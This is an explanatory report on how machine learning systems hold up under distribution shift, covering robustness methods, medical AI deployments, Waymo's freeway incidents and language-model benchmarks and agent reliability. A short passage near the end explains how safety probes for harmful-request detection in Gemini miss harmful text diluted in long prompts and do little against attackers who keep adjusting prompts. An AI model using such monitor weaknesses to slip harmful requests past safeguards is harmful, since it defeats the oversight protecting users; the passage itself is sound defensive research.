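| N | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Using data from hospital A alone, ordinary training selects M and group DRO selects O. For group DRO to select O, however, someone must have suspected the marker and recorded it for every patient. If the groups were instead men and women, and the marker worked equally well for both, group DRO would also select M.

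Leaving a group out of group DRO can harm that group. Suppose ordinary training gives error rates of 10% for men, 20% for women and 10% for children, and an alternative model gives 15%, 15% and 40%. Group DRO with only men and women as groups selects the alternative, because its worst rate for those groups is 15% instead of 20%, and the children's error rate quadruples. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that this risk is general. Any division of a population contains at least one group that developers cannot safely omit. If they omit it, either ordinary training was already optimal for the remaining groups, or some group DRO solution does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training.

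Invariance methods use data from several settings to look for features that predict the answer in the same way in all of them. The best known is invariant risk minimisation (IRM). Given labelled data from hospitals A and B, such a method could learn to rely on the opacity, because its agreement with the label stays at 80% while the marker's falls from 95% to 50%. With data from A alone, the method would have nothing to compare. Data from six hospitals that all keep the scanner in the pneumonia ward would be no better, because the marker would look like the most reliable sign in every hospital.

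A broader form of distributionally robust optimisation protects against every distribution within some distance *r* of the training data, without needing groups. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derive limits on how much worse a model can do in a new setting than the best model available there. If the new distribution is at distance *d*, the limit for ordinary training contains a term proportional to *d*. Protection up to distance *r* replaces *d* in this term with *d* − *r*, or with zero if *r* is larger than *d*, but adds a penalty that grows with *r*. This penalty applies even if the shift turns out to be small, so a developer needs to know roughly how large the shift will be to choose *r* sensibly.

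### Ordinary training is hard to beat

The methods are plausible in theory, but their results are mixed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a shared benchmark for methods that learn from several settings and are then tested on a new one. It covered seven datasets and nine algorithms. Ordinary training, when implemented carefully, matched the best published results on every dataset.

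Part of the explanation is that earlier comparisons were unfair because they used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing the final model. How the model is chosen matters because a method usually produces many candidates, and a developer with no data from the new setting must pick one without knowing how any of them will do there. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete unless it specifies how to make this choice.

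DomainBed also has faults. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that its rules could let information about the test setting leak into training, and that the definition of the task does not address networks already trained on other data. If that data was millions of internet photographs, it may have included examples of the "new" setting. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) adds that the usual scores do not show why a method failed, and proposes splitting its error into separate components.

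Salaudeen and colleagues' work on misspecified benchmarks suggests another reason ordinary training did well on DomainBed. Methods like IRM are designed to remove shortcuts, which lowers accuracy on a benchmark where those shortcuts still work. By this argument, DomainBed's tests resembled a move from hospital A to D more than a move from A to C.

Results from 2026 fit this explanation. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) used Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label during training but is misleading at test time. The benchmark is a model trained on grey digits, which cannot use colour as a shortcut.

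| Training method | Shifted accuracy, 500 training examples | Shifted accuracy, 2,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Grey digits | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 91.0% |
| Ordinary training | 69.0% | 90.0% |

IRM beat ordinary training by only 3 points with 500 examples and 1 point with 2,000, whereas quadrupling the data raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 21 points. The paper argues that special methods are most likely to help when the shortcut is simple and changes a lot, as colour does here. They are less likely to help on DomainBed's datasets, where the changes are subtle and involve many features at once.

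Methods that can also use data from the new setting can achieve much larger gains. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports accuracy gains over ordinary training of 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 49.5 points on CelebA, using a small amount of unlabelled data from the test setting. In Waterbirds, the background misleads models about the type of bird, and in CelebA, a person's gender misleads them about hair colour. Some rival methods in the same comparison did worse than ordinary training. The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are among the most impressive recent results, but both datasets are unusually favourable because each has one strong, well-known shortcut. On Coloured MNIST, the gain was 6.6 points.

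### When nobody has labelled the groups

Developers rarely know all the groups that matter, and the groups most at risk are often tiny. Delzer and Bender (2026) retested several methods under these conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They used little data and very strong shortcuts, and also left the shortcuts in the validation data, as would happen at hospital A.

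Four of the five methods, including group DRO, need group labels. Three of the five use explanations of the model's decisions to correct shortcuts, and these generally did better than the other two. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, the one method that doesn't need group labels. It alters an image just enough to change the model's answer, then adds the altered image to the training data with the correct label. For rule M, this would mean printing the marker on a healthy patient's X-ray and keeping the label "no pneumonia". With enough such examples in the training data, the marker no longer predicts pneumonia.

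The ranking warrants some caution because Bender also led the 2023 paper that introduced the winning method. The obstacles Bender's team reports are probably more dependable. Labelling groups by hand is often infeasible, and the automatic tool they tried worked poorly with complex features and very small groups. The validation data also contained too few patients from the smallest groups to show reliably which version of a model was best, so a developer can have a method that works and still be unable to choose the right settings for it.

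MARLA, a method from Gourabathina and colleagues, uses no group labels. It starts with an ordinarily trained model and finds held-out examples for which the model gives the correct answer a low probability. It then looks for what these examples have in common in the model's internal representation, and learns a small correction that applies only there. MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and was within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. On intensive-care records, it raised worst-group accuracy from 72.1% to 78.2%. On a registry of heart patients, the gain was only 0.9 points, but IRM did 3.4 points worse than ordinary training there.

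MARLA can learn only from mistakes that appear in the held-out data. Rule M's errors at hospital A would appear there, so MARLA could learn from them. If the marker had matched every diagnosis at A, there would be no errors to learn from.

### CLIP and the choice of baseline

The best-known gain in robustness came from changing the training data and method together. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learns from captioned pictures from the internet and can then sort pictures into categories without training on labelled examples of those categories. On shifted versions of ImageNet, CLIP and similar models were far more accurate than ordinary ImageNet models with the same accuracy on the original test set.

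One explanation is the training data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that earlier work found models trained on YFCC, a collection of 15 million captioned pictures, more robust than models trained on ImageNet. They repeated the comparison and got the same result, as long as they measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

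But ImageNet is unfamiliar data for a model trained on YFCC. When Shi and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on a YFCC test set instead, the result reversed, and the ImageNet models appeared more robust. In both cases, the models whose "ordinary" test data was unfamiliar scored low on it, so the line predicted a low score under shift, which they could easily beat.

Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both ordinary test sets at once. If *x* and *y* are a model's accuracies on the two, the prediction β satisfies

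logit(β) = *a* × logit(*x*) + *b* × logit(*y*) + *c*

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) stretches the scale much as the probit does, and *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers that fit the models as closely as possible. The line becomes a plane. In a similar comparison between models trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, the ImageNet models' average effective robustness on one shifted test fell from +3.9 points to +0.6. The gains of CLIP-like models also diminished under the new measure.

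This shows that the original comparison was unfair as a measure of effective robustness, but it does not change CLIP's accuracy under shift. It is also consistent with the data explanation, because if broad training data raise accuracy on many kinds of pictures, a formula that accounts for accuracy on many kinds of pictures will subtract that benefit. The plane is the better way to test whether CLIP's training method makes it especially resistant to shift, but for choosing a model to use on unfamiliar pictures, its accuracy on them matters, whatever the reason for it.

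Miller and colleagues had already found that pretraining on other data helps only in some cases. On wildlife photographs, the line relating test accuracy to shifted accuracy was different for networks pretrained on ImageNet than for the other models, but on CIFAR-10 and satellite images it was the same. On the tissue slides, pretraining did not make shifted accuracy any more predictable.

Training on broad data does not eliminate shortcuts either. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested 15 models that answer questions about pictures, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. They collected 124 real pictures with a misleading cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day, and generated ten similar pictures for each. The best model answered 51% of the questions about the generated pictures correctly, compared with 41% for guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources,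 the models scored between 64% and 85%. The pictures came from GPT-4o's own mistakes, so they overstate how often such failures happen, and all 15 models are now old.

The same study suggests that avoiding shortcuts is partly a general skill. Further training on generated pictures for some of the cues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, from 35% to 78% on real pictures with cues it had not trained on. Its overall performance fell by 14%, because the cues that mislead a model in unusual pictures give the right answer in most ordinary ones.

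## Deployed systems in medicine and driving

The invented example of hospitals A, B and C closely resembles a real study. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays and tested them across three American sources, which together supplied 158,323 images: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

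Medical studies often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those institutions, but only 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

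The likely cause is that the networks used the hospital where an X-ray was taken as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two hospitals. In the pooled data, roughly nine in ten pneumonia cases therefore came from Mount Sinai, while eight in ten of the other images came from NIH. A program that used only the hospital, and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, would have had an AUC of 0.861. Networks could easily do the same, because they could identify which of the two hospitals had taken an X-ray with more than 99.9% accuracy.

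Zech and colleagues checked this explanation by resampling the training data. When pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals, the model performed about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one of them, the model's score rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. The problem therefore came from combining data from different hospitals, which is the obvious remedy for a model trained at only one. The size of the drop in Indiana is uncertain because the data from there included only about 40 pneumonia cases.

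A model can also be less accurate on different data from the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a model for recognising COVID-19 on X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on one collection and 0.67 on a second from the same place. The second collection ran eleven months later, but the two overlapped for most of a year, so the time difference may not fully explain the drop.

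### A sepsis alarm used in hundreds of hospitals

Those X-ray models were research projects, but hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis model when outsiders began to test it. Epic is a large American supplier of electronic health records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors want to catch early. The model estimates the risk from a patient's record and raises an alarm when it is high.

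The first version of Epic's sepsis model used a formula with fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model raised alarms for 18% of all patients but missed two thirds of those with sepsis. About one in eight patients who set off an alarm had sepsis.

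| Version | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic's own figures | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | University of Michigan | 0.63 |
| 1 | Range across outside tests | 0.47–0.83 |
| 2 | Four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |

The third row comes from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some of its range, from worse than guessing to quite good, probably reflects how researchers measure performance rather than how badly the model transfers between hospitals. Many researchers use each patient's highest risk score during the stay, which may come after doctors have already noticed the sepsis and ordered tests. In that case, the model gets credit for a warning nobody needed. Researchers also define sepsis in different ways, which changes which alarms count as correct.

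Epic released a second version in November 2022, trained on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. Even the lowest of the four AUCs was close to the best result for the old version. This is encouraging for local training, but Epic also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the local data.

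The new version's performance still varied a lot between institutions. A buyer who had set a tolerance of 0.05 on the AUC would not have counted it as robust across these four. Most of its alarms were false, which is common when a disease is rare and can happen even with a high AUC. The study recommends that hospitals silence some alerts and check the model on their own patients before relying on it. This check matters more under local training, because each hospital now has a different model and a good result at one is little evidence of how the others will perform. Yet the study notes that health systems commonly install such tools without any internal check.

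### Software that declines to answer

A sepsis model gives every patient a score, even when the record is unusual. But Google's software for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, was built to reject photographs it couldn't grade. In 2019 Paisan Ruamviboonsuk's team tested it on stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The software found 97% of the cases that needed a referral, while human graders found 74%.

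Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed nurses using the system at eleven Thai clinics. The software rejected 21% of the first 1,838 photographs. Many clinics couldn't darken the room properly, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs were dim. Patients whose photographs were rejected might have to travel to a specialist on another day, and nurses were frustrated when the software rejected photographs that looked fine to them.

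The rejections may well have prevented wrong diagnoses, and the study did not measure accuracy. But they also left photographs without a diagnosis. If a model rejects 21% of photographs and is correct on 95% of the rest, the clinic gets a correct answer for only 75% of all its photographs.

Later results from Thailand were much better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reported a prospective study of more than 7,600 patients at nine primary care sites. The software found 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for retina specialists who reviewed the same photographs, and both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. The difficulties in the early clinics were temporary and came as much from fixable problems with rooms, cameras and internet connections as from the model.

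*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) describes a larger example of software that answers only some of the time, in a study of about 463,000 women at twelve German breast screening sites. The software labelled a mammogram "normal" only when its confidence was high, which happened for a little over half of them. It also warned radiologists who were about to dismiss an image it rated highly suspicious, and it left the rest unlabelled. Radiologists who used it found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women for further tests.

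Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment missed. Radiologists also continued to read every mammogram, so the study is good evidence that the combination of software and radiologists works in ordinary clinics, but weaker evidence about how the software would perform alone.

### Waymo's record on city streets

Driverless cars have a much longer record of unsupervised work than any of these medical systems. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Over that distance its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been on the same streets. The table gives injury crashes per million miles:

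| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

How well Waymo's performance holds up from city to city depends on whether it is measured by Waymo's own crash rate or by its advantage over human drivers. The advantage shrinks from 90% in San Francisco to 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because human drivers in Los Angeles crash much less per mile. If Waymo's cars had crashed as rarely there as in San Francisco, the advantage would still have been only 73%. Across the five areas, Waymo's crash rate varies by a factor of less than two, and the human rate by a factor of more than three.

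Waymo compiled these figures itself, but it took the crashes from reports it must file under federal rules, and anyone can download the data. It raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, reached a similar conclusion. It counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles.

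Waymo also acknowledges that none of these cities gets much snow and that the human figures exclude freeways, where it says it has driven too few miles for a statistical comparison.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's cars have driven into construction zones on freeways. The company described the first incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a mandatory filing with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). On 11 and 19 April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo said the software may have prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the zone, or may have failed to recognise the zone.

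Waymo took its cars off freeways, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning the cars to freeways on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one.

It didn't solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes two of the events that prompted California to act. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on Route 101. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

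California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the driverless service there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. On 19 November it filed two recalls, which Rivers says appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes and still had no permanent remedy at the end of the month. The other concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who then became hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software for this second recall before filing it.

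### How the average and the failures fit together

The 82% figure is consistent with the freeway ban, most simply because it covers only city streets. No one could have used it to predict what would happen on freeways, just as no one could have used a test at hospital A to predict what would happen at hospital C.

A count of injury crashes also misses failures that injure no one. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, so they would not have added to the count even if it had included freeways. Such a count doesn't distinguish a car that drives at speed past road workers without hitting anyone from one that stays out of the work zone.

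A circumstance that caused injuries could have no visible effect on the average if it were rare enough. Suppose one mile in 100,000 had an unusual hazard, and Waymo's cars had injury crashes there at 100 times the ordinary human rate. They would have driven about 2,700 such miles and had one extra crash on top of roughly 180 others. The overall reduction in injury crashes would still round to 82%.

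Waymo's average safety record is very good, and it is the right figure for a passenger deciding whether a city trip is safer with Waymo than with an ordinary driver. It is evidence that the cars are reliable in the mix of conditions they drove in. The claim that they are robust to lane closures covers every closure in some range, and two dozen incursions in eight months refute any strict version of that claim. Nobody outside the company can calculate the failure rate at closures, because outsiders don't know how many the cars handled correctly.

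The thirteen spring incidents also clustered on three dates, with seven on a single day. Every car in a fleet runs similar software, so if one misreads a row of cones, the others are likely to repeat the mistake, whereas another human driver may well read the cones correctly. Failures in a fleet are therefore not independent, and its incident-free miles are weaker evidence of safety than the same number driven by thousands of different people.

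### Restricting where the system works

Waymo responded to the freeway problem by shrinking the system's intended domain, meaning the conditions in which it is supposed to work. This is the most dependable way to make a system robust without improving its model, because it keeps the system away from conditions it handles badly, in this case freeway construction zones.

Pausing freeway rides reduces the coverage of Waymo's service. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Passengers there can still travel on ordinary streets, but longer trips will often be slower.

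Restricting a system to a domain works only if the system can detect when it is about to leave that domain. Floods are harder to detect than freeways, which are on the map and don't move. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo disclosed that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. NHTSA recorded that Waymo's interim remedy was to tighten the weather limits on its service and update its maps. Weather is only a rough guide to which roads will flood, so limits strict enough to keep cars out of the water will probably also prevent rides on roads that would have stayed dry.

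The construction closures in Phoenix were planned, so a good list of roadworks could have kept Waymo's cars away from them. Waymo said in June that it had improved how it identifies planned construction zones, but no list will include a lane that police closed five minutes ago.

Restrictions also make averages harder to compare over time. If a company stops driving in the conditions where its system does worst, its safety record will improve even if the software is no better. Passengers benefit, but the improved record does not show whether the software could handle those conditions if the company allowed them again. A comparison of two companies' safety records therefore needs to account for how much driving each company declines to do.

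### Handing over to a person

Waymo's cars can contact a human agent for information about an unusual scene, and Waymo says this remote assistance helps it expand safely. Software that refers a difficult X-ray to a radiologist works in a similar way, but the X-ray can wait until the next day. A car at freeway speed must respond safely within a few seconds, and stopping in a live lane is also dangerous.

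Hand-over also depends on the software detecting that it needs help. If it classifies a closed lane as open, nothing triggers a call for help. The June update made more remote assistance possible once a car had entered a construction zone, which helps to get the car out but comes too late to keep it from entering. Abstention in medicine has the same weakness. The Thai software could reject a dim photograph because dimness is visible, but the X-rays that mislead a model may look ordinary, as they do at hospital C.

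Epic's sepsis alarms show how a hand-over from system to human can fail on the human side. Each alarm passes a decision to a nurse or doctor, and when most alarms are false, staff have good reason to stop paying attention. Lowering the threshold flags more sepsis cases, but the extra alarms help patients only if staff still read them.

### Monitoring and repair

Every remedy so far depends on someone noticing the failures. Waymo is well placed to notice them because it owns its cars and their sensors record each trip. Its safety committee met the day after the incursions of 18 May and restricted freeway driving. Hospitals rarely get such quick feedback.

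The company kept good records but was slower to act on them in the autumn. The incidents began around 1 October, and the nationwide pause came in mid-November, after the California order. This may be partly because no single event looked decisive. If the company had set a limit on incursions in advance, much as the draft ISO test requires for performance drops, it would have known when to stop.

Outsiders are sometimes the first to notice that a fix has failed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how Waymo recalled its software in late 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus would drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo finished the update on 17 November and believed that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that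 the Austin school district counted five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made the changes. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations NHTSA is examining happened after the update, according to Claims Journal.

The school bus and freeway updates may still have lowered Waymo's failure rate. Its fleet kept growing, so a lower rate could have produced as many incidents as before, and the public record doesn't include the rates. Both cases show that fixing known incidents is weak evidence that the software will handle new ones. Engineers who adjust software until it handles the recorded failures need to test it on new closures and new encounters with school buses, just as a model tuned on a reused test set needs new test data.

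Potter reports that California now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles before it reopens its freeways to them. The amount of testing this takes depends on how rare a failure has to be. To be 95% confident that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with different closures and no failures. The closures must differ because ten cars passing the same row of cones are closer to one test than to ten.

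## Language models and agents

Language models are harder to test than Waymo's self-driving cars because people use the same model to summarise contracts, write software and plan holidays. Waymo knows that its cars handle lane closures badly, and it can count how many different closures they pass. Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a web browser or a customer database, are also harder to test than the cars.

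For a language model, neither the training distribution nor the deployment distribution is well defined. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text and often don't disclose which, so outsiders can't tell whether a medical question in Portuguese is unfamiliar to a model or resembles many of its training examples. Deployment has no single distribution either, since a law firm and a teenager send very different requests. When X-ray software trained at one hospital is used at another, the change can be described by comparing the two hospitals, but a chatbot has no comparable starting point. Effective robustness is also poorly defined for language models, because it depends on which test counts as the ordinary one.

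When nobody knows what a model's training data contained, researchers mostly choose a reference setting themselves. They fix the tasks, the wording and the tools, measure how well the model does, then change one thing and measure again. A claim of robustness can then specify what should stay the same and under which changes. But the reference score may be too high, which would distort the comparison.

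### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or close copies of them. It can easily happen by accident, because researchers publish tests on the internet, where developers collect training text.

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, can look just like a lack of robustness. If 30% of a test's questions were in the training data, and a model gets 95% of those right but only 70% of the others, it scores 77.5%. On new questions of the same kind and difficulty it would score 70%, so a tester would record a drop of 7.5 points although the circumstances hadn't changed. Recht and colleagues' rebuilt image tests hardly changed the ranking of models, but contamination could, because the questions may be in only some developers' training data.

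Developers can also optimise a model for a benchmark without having seen its questions, for example by training on similar ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) classifies a benchmark as "optimized for" if at least one leading lab has reported a score on it. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, meets this criterion, but GeoBench doesn't. The rule is crude, since a lab can report a score without having trained for the benchmark, but outsiders rarely have better information.

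The most direct remedy is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 NIST announced AITE, a testing programme that uses datasets model developers cannot access. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers can contribute datasets for NIST to test leading models on, and developers can submit their own models. Secrecy prevents contamination, but a developer could still submit many versions of a model and release the one with the best score.

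### Two meanings of a benchmark score

Even an uncontaminated score can estimate either benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, or generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report.

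The two have different margins of error. Let *n* be the number of questions and *K* the number of times the model answers each. Let B be the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and W the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. The variance of the measured score is then

- W/(*Kn*) as an estimate of benchmark accuracy
- (B + W/*K*)/*n* as an estimate of generalised accuracy

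Take a test with 200 questions and two invented models that both score 80%. The first always gets the same 160 questions right and the same 40 wrong. The second has an 80% chance of getting any question right. The table shows the 95% margins of error in percentage points:

| Estimate | First model, 1 run | First model, 10 runs | Second model, 1 run | Second model, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 0 | 0 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
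| Generalised accuracy | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.8 |

A buyer can learn more about the first model only by adding questions to the test, not by repeating it. For the second model, repeating the test is as useful as adding questions.

Real models show a milder form of both patterns. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the publication, describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models answered repeated questions more consistently, but their success varied more between questions. On problems about whether an argument is valid, they were less consistent on repeated questions, but their success varied less between questions. The publication's data come from 22 models and three benchmarks. In some cases, two models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a buyer with slightly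 different questions would have had little reason to prefer the higher-scoring model.

Generalised accuracy assumes that new questions resemble the old ones, so a good score is not evidence that a model will cope with changed circumstances. The score reflects generalisation in the textbook sense, not "generalizability" as NIST's risk framework uses the term.

Many benchmarks also hold constant conditions that vary in everyday use. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compares answers to the same prompts across modalities, with and without web search, and over repeated runs. Its statistical model gives each prompt its own baseline, so that a few hard prompts don't make one condition look worse than another.

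### Repeated runs, new wording and faulty tools

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) is the most thorough recent study of agents. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent works in an airline's customer service and can change bookings or issue refunds.

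| What changed | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Five runs of each task | Low consistency in every model |
| Wording | Five paraphrases of each task, written by GPT-4o | Large differences between models, with modest gains in the newest |
| Working tools | Tool and login faults, with a probability of 20% | Most models close to the top score |
| Tool formats | New names for fields, new date and response formats | Most models close to the top score |

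The first row is surprising, because Rabanser and colleagues set the models' deliberate randomness to zero wherever the developer allowed it. Some variation remains because computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. One different word early in a task can then change what an agent does in later steps.

One measure of an agent's consistency is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a given task. Two agents that are both 80% accurate can have very different scores. An agent that always succeeds at 80% of tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1, while an agent with an 80% chance of success at every task scores about 0.36 if there are many runs. The second agent would complete the same task correctly five times in a row only 33% of the time.

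Inconsistency also makes robustness harder to measure. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, one run of the 26 tasks has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so a 10-point drop after rewording could easily be chance. Running each task five times reduces the margin to about 7 points if every task has the same 80% chance of success.

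One robustness score for agents is the accuracy after a change divided by the accuracy before it, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% and one that falls from 40% to 36% both score 0.9. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, as in the draft ISO test's performance-drop method, the first agent would fail and the second would pass.

Agents cope with broken tools but not with rephrased requests, possibly because a broken tool usually returns an error message that prompts the agent to try again, while nothing warns an agent that it has misread a sentence. The fault tests may also have been too easy, and Rabanser and colleagues say that they cover only some of the changes agents meet in practice. If GPT-4o slightly changed the meaning of a request when paraphrasing it, the correct action may have changed too, and a sensible agent would appear fragile.

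Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The improvements were small partly because robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score, and two of its three parts were already near their maximum for most models. The models' stated confidence came to match their success rate more closely. But on GAIA, it became no better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the newest models it became worse. This matters for systems that use confidence to decide which cases to hand to a person.

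Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. That variety may be welcome in creative work. The study's newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have stronger successors, which may be more consistent.

How consistent a buyer needs an agent to be depends on who checks its work. An agent that unpredictably fails at one task in ten can be useful to a programmer who reads its code, but would be unacceptable if it issued refunds on its own. In comments on a NIST draft on evaluating AI, Princeton researchers asked the agency to make reliability a "first-class" objective of testing alongside accuracy. They described their findings as preliminary but consistent with a growing number of reports from the field.

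### Longer inputs

A model's safeguards can be less robust than the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers, called probes, that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe uses the internal activity of Google's Gemini model as the model processes a prompt, so it takes very little computation to run. Probes trained on short prompts did not work well on long ones.

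Probes can miss harmful text in a long prompt because many of them average their scores over the whole prompt. Suppose a probe gives each harmful word a score of 1 and every other word a score of 0. If 100 harmful words appear in a 200-word prompt, the average is 0.5. If the same words appear in a 100,000-word prompt, the average is 0.001, and the probe will probably miss them.

Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest score instead of the average. In the example, that score is 1 for both prompts. But a longer prompt gives the probe more chances to be wrong. If one harmless word in a million got a high score by accident, a harmless 200-word prompt would set off a false alarm 0.02% of the time, and a harmless 100,000-word prompt about 10%.

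Kramár and colleagues found that training probes on long prompts raised training costs more than tenfold for similar results. They got better results by training on more varied prompts and passing uncertain cases to a full language model. With about 8% of prompts passed on, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. The probes became more robust to prompt length, but the combination did little against attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until one works.

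### Robots that grasp at nothing

Robots use similar models, called policies, to turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Developers often test policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. The best policies now complete these tasks almost every time.

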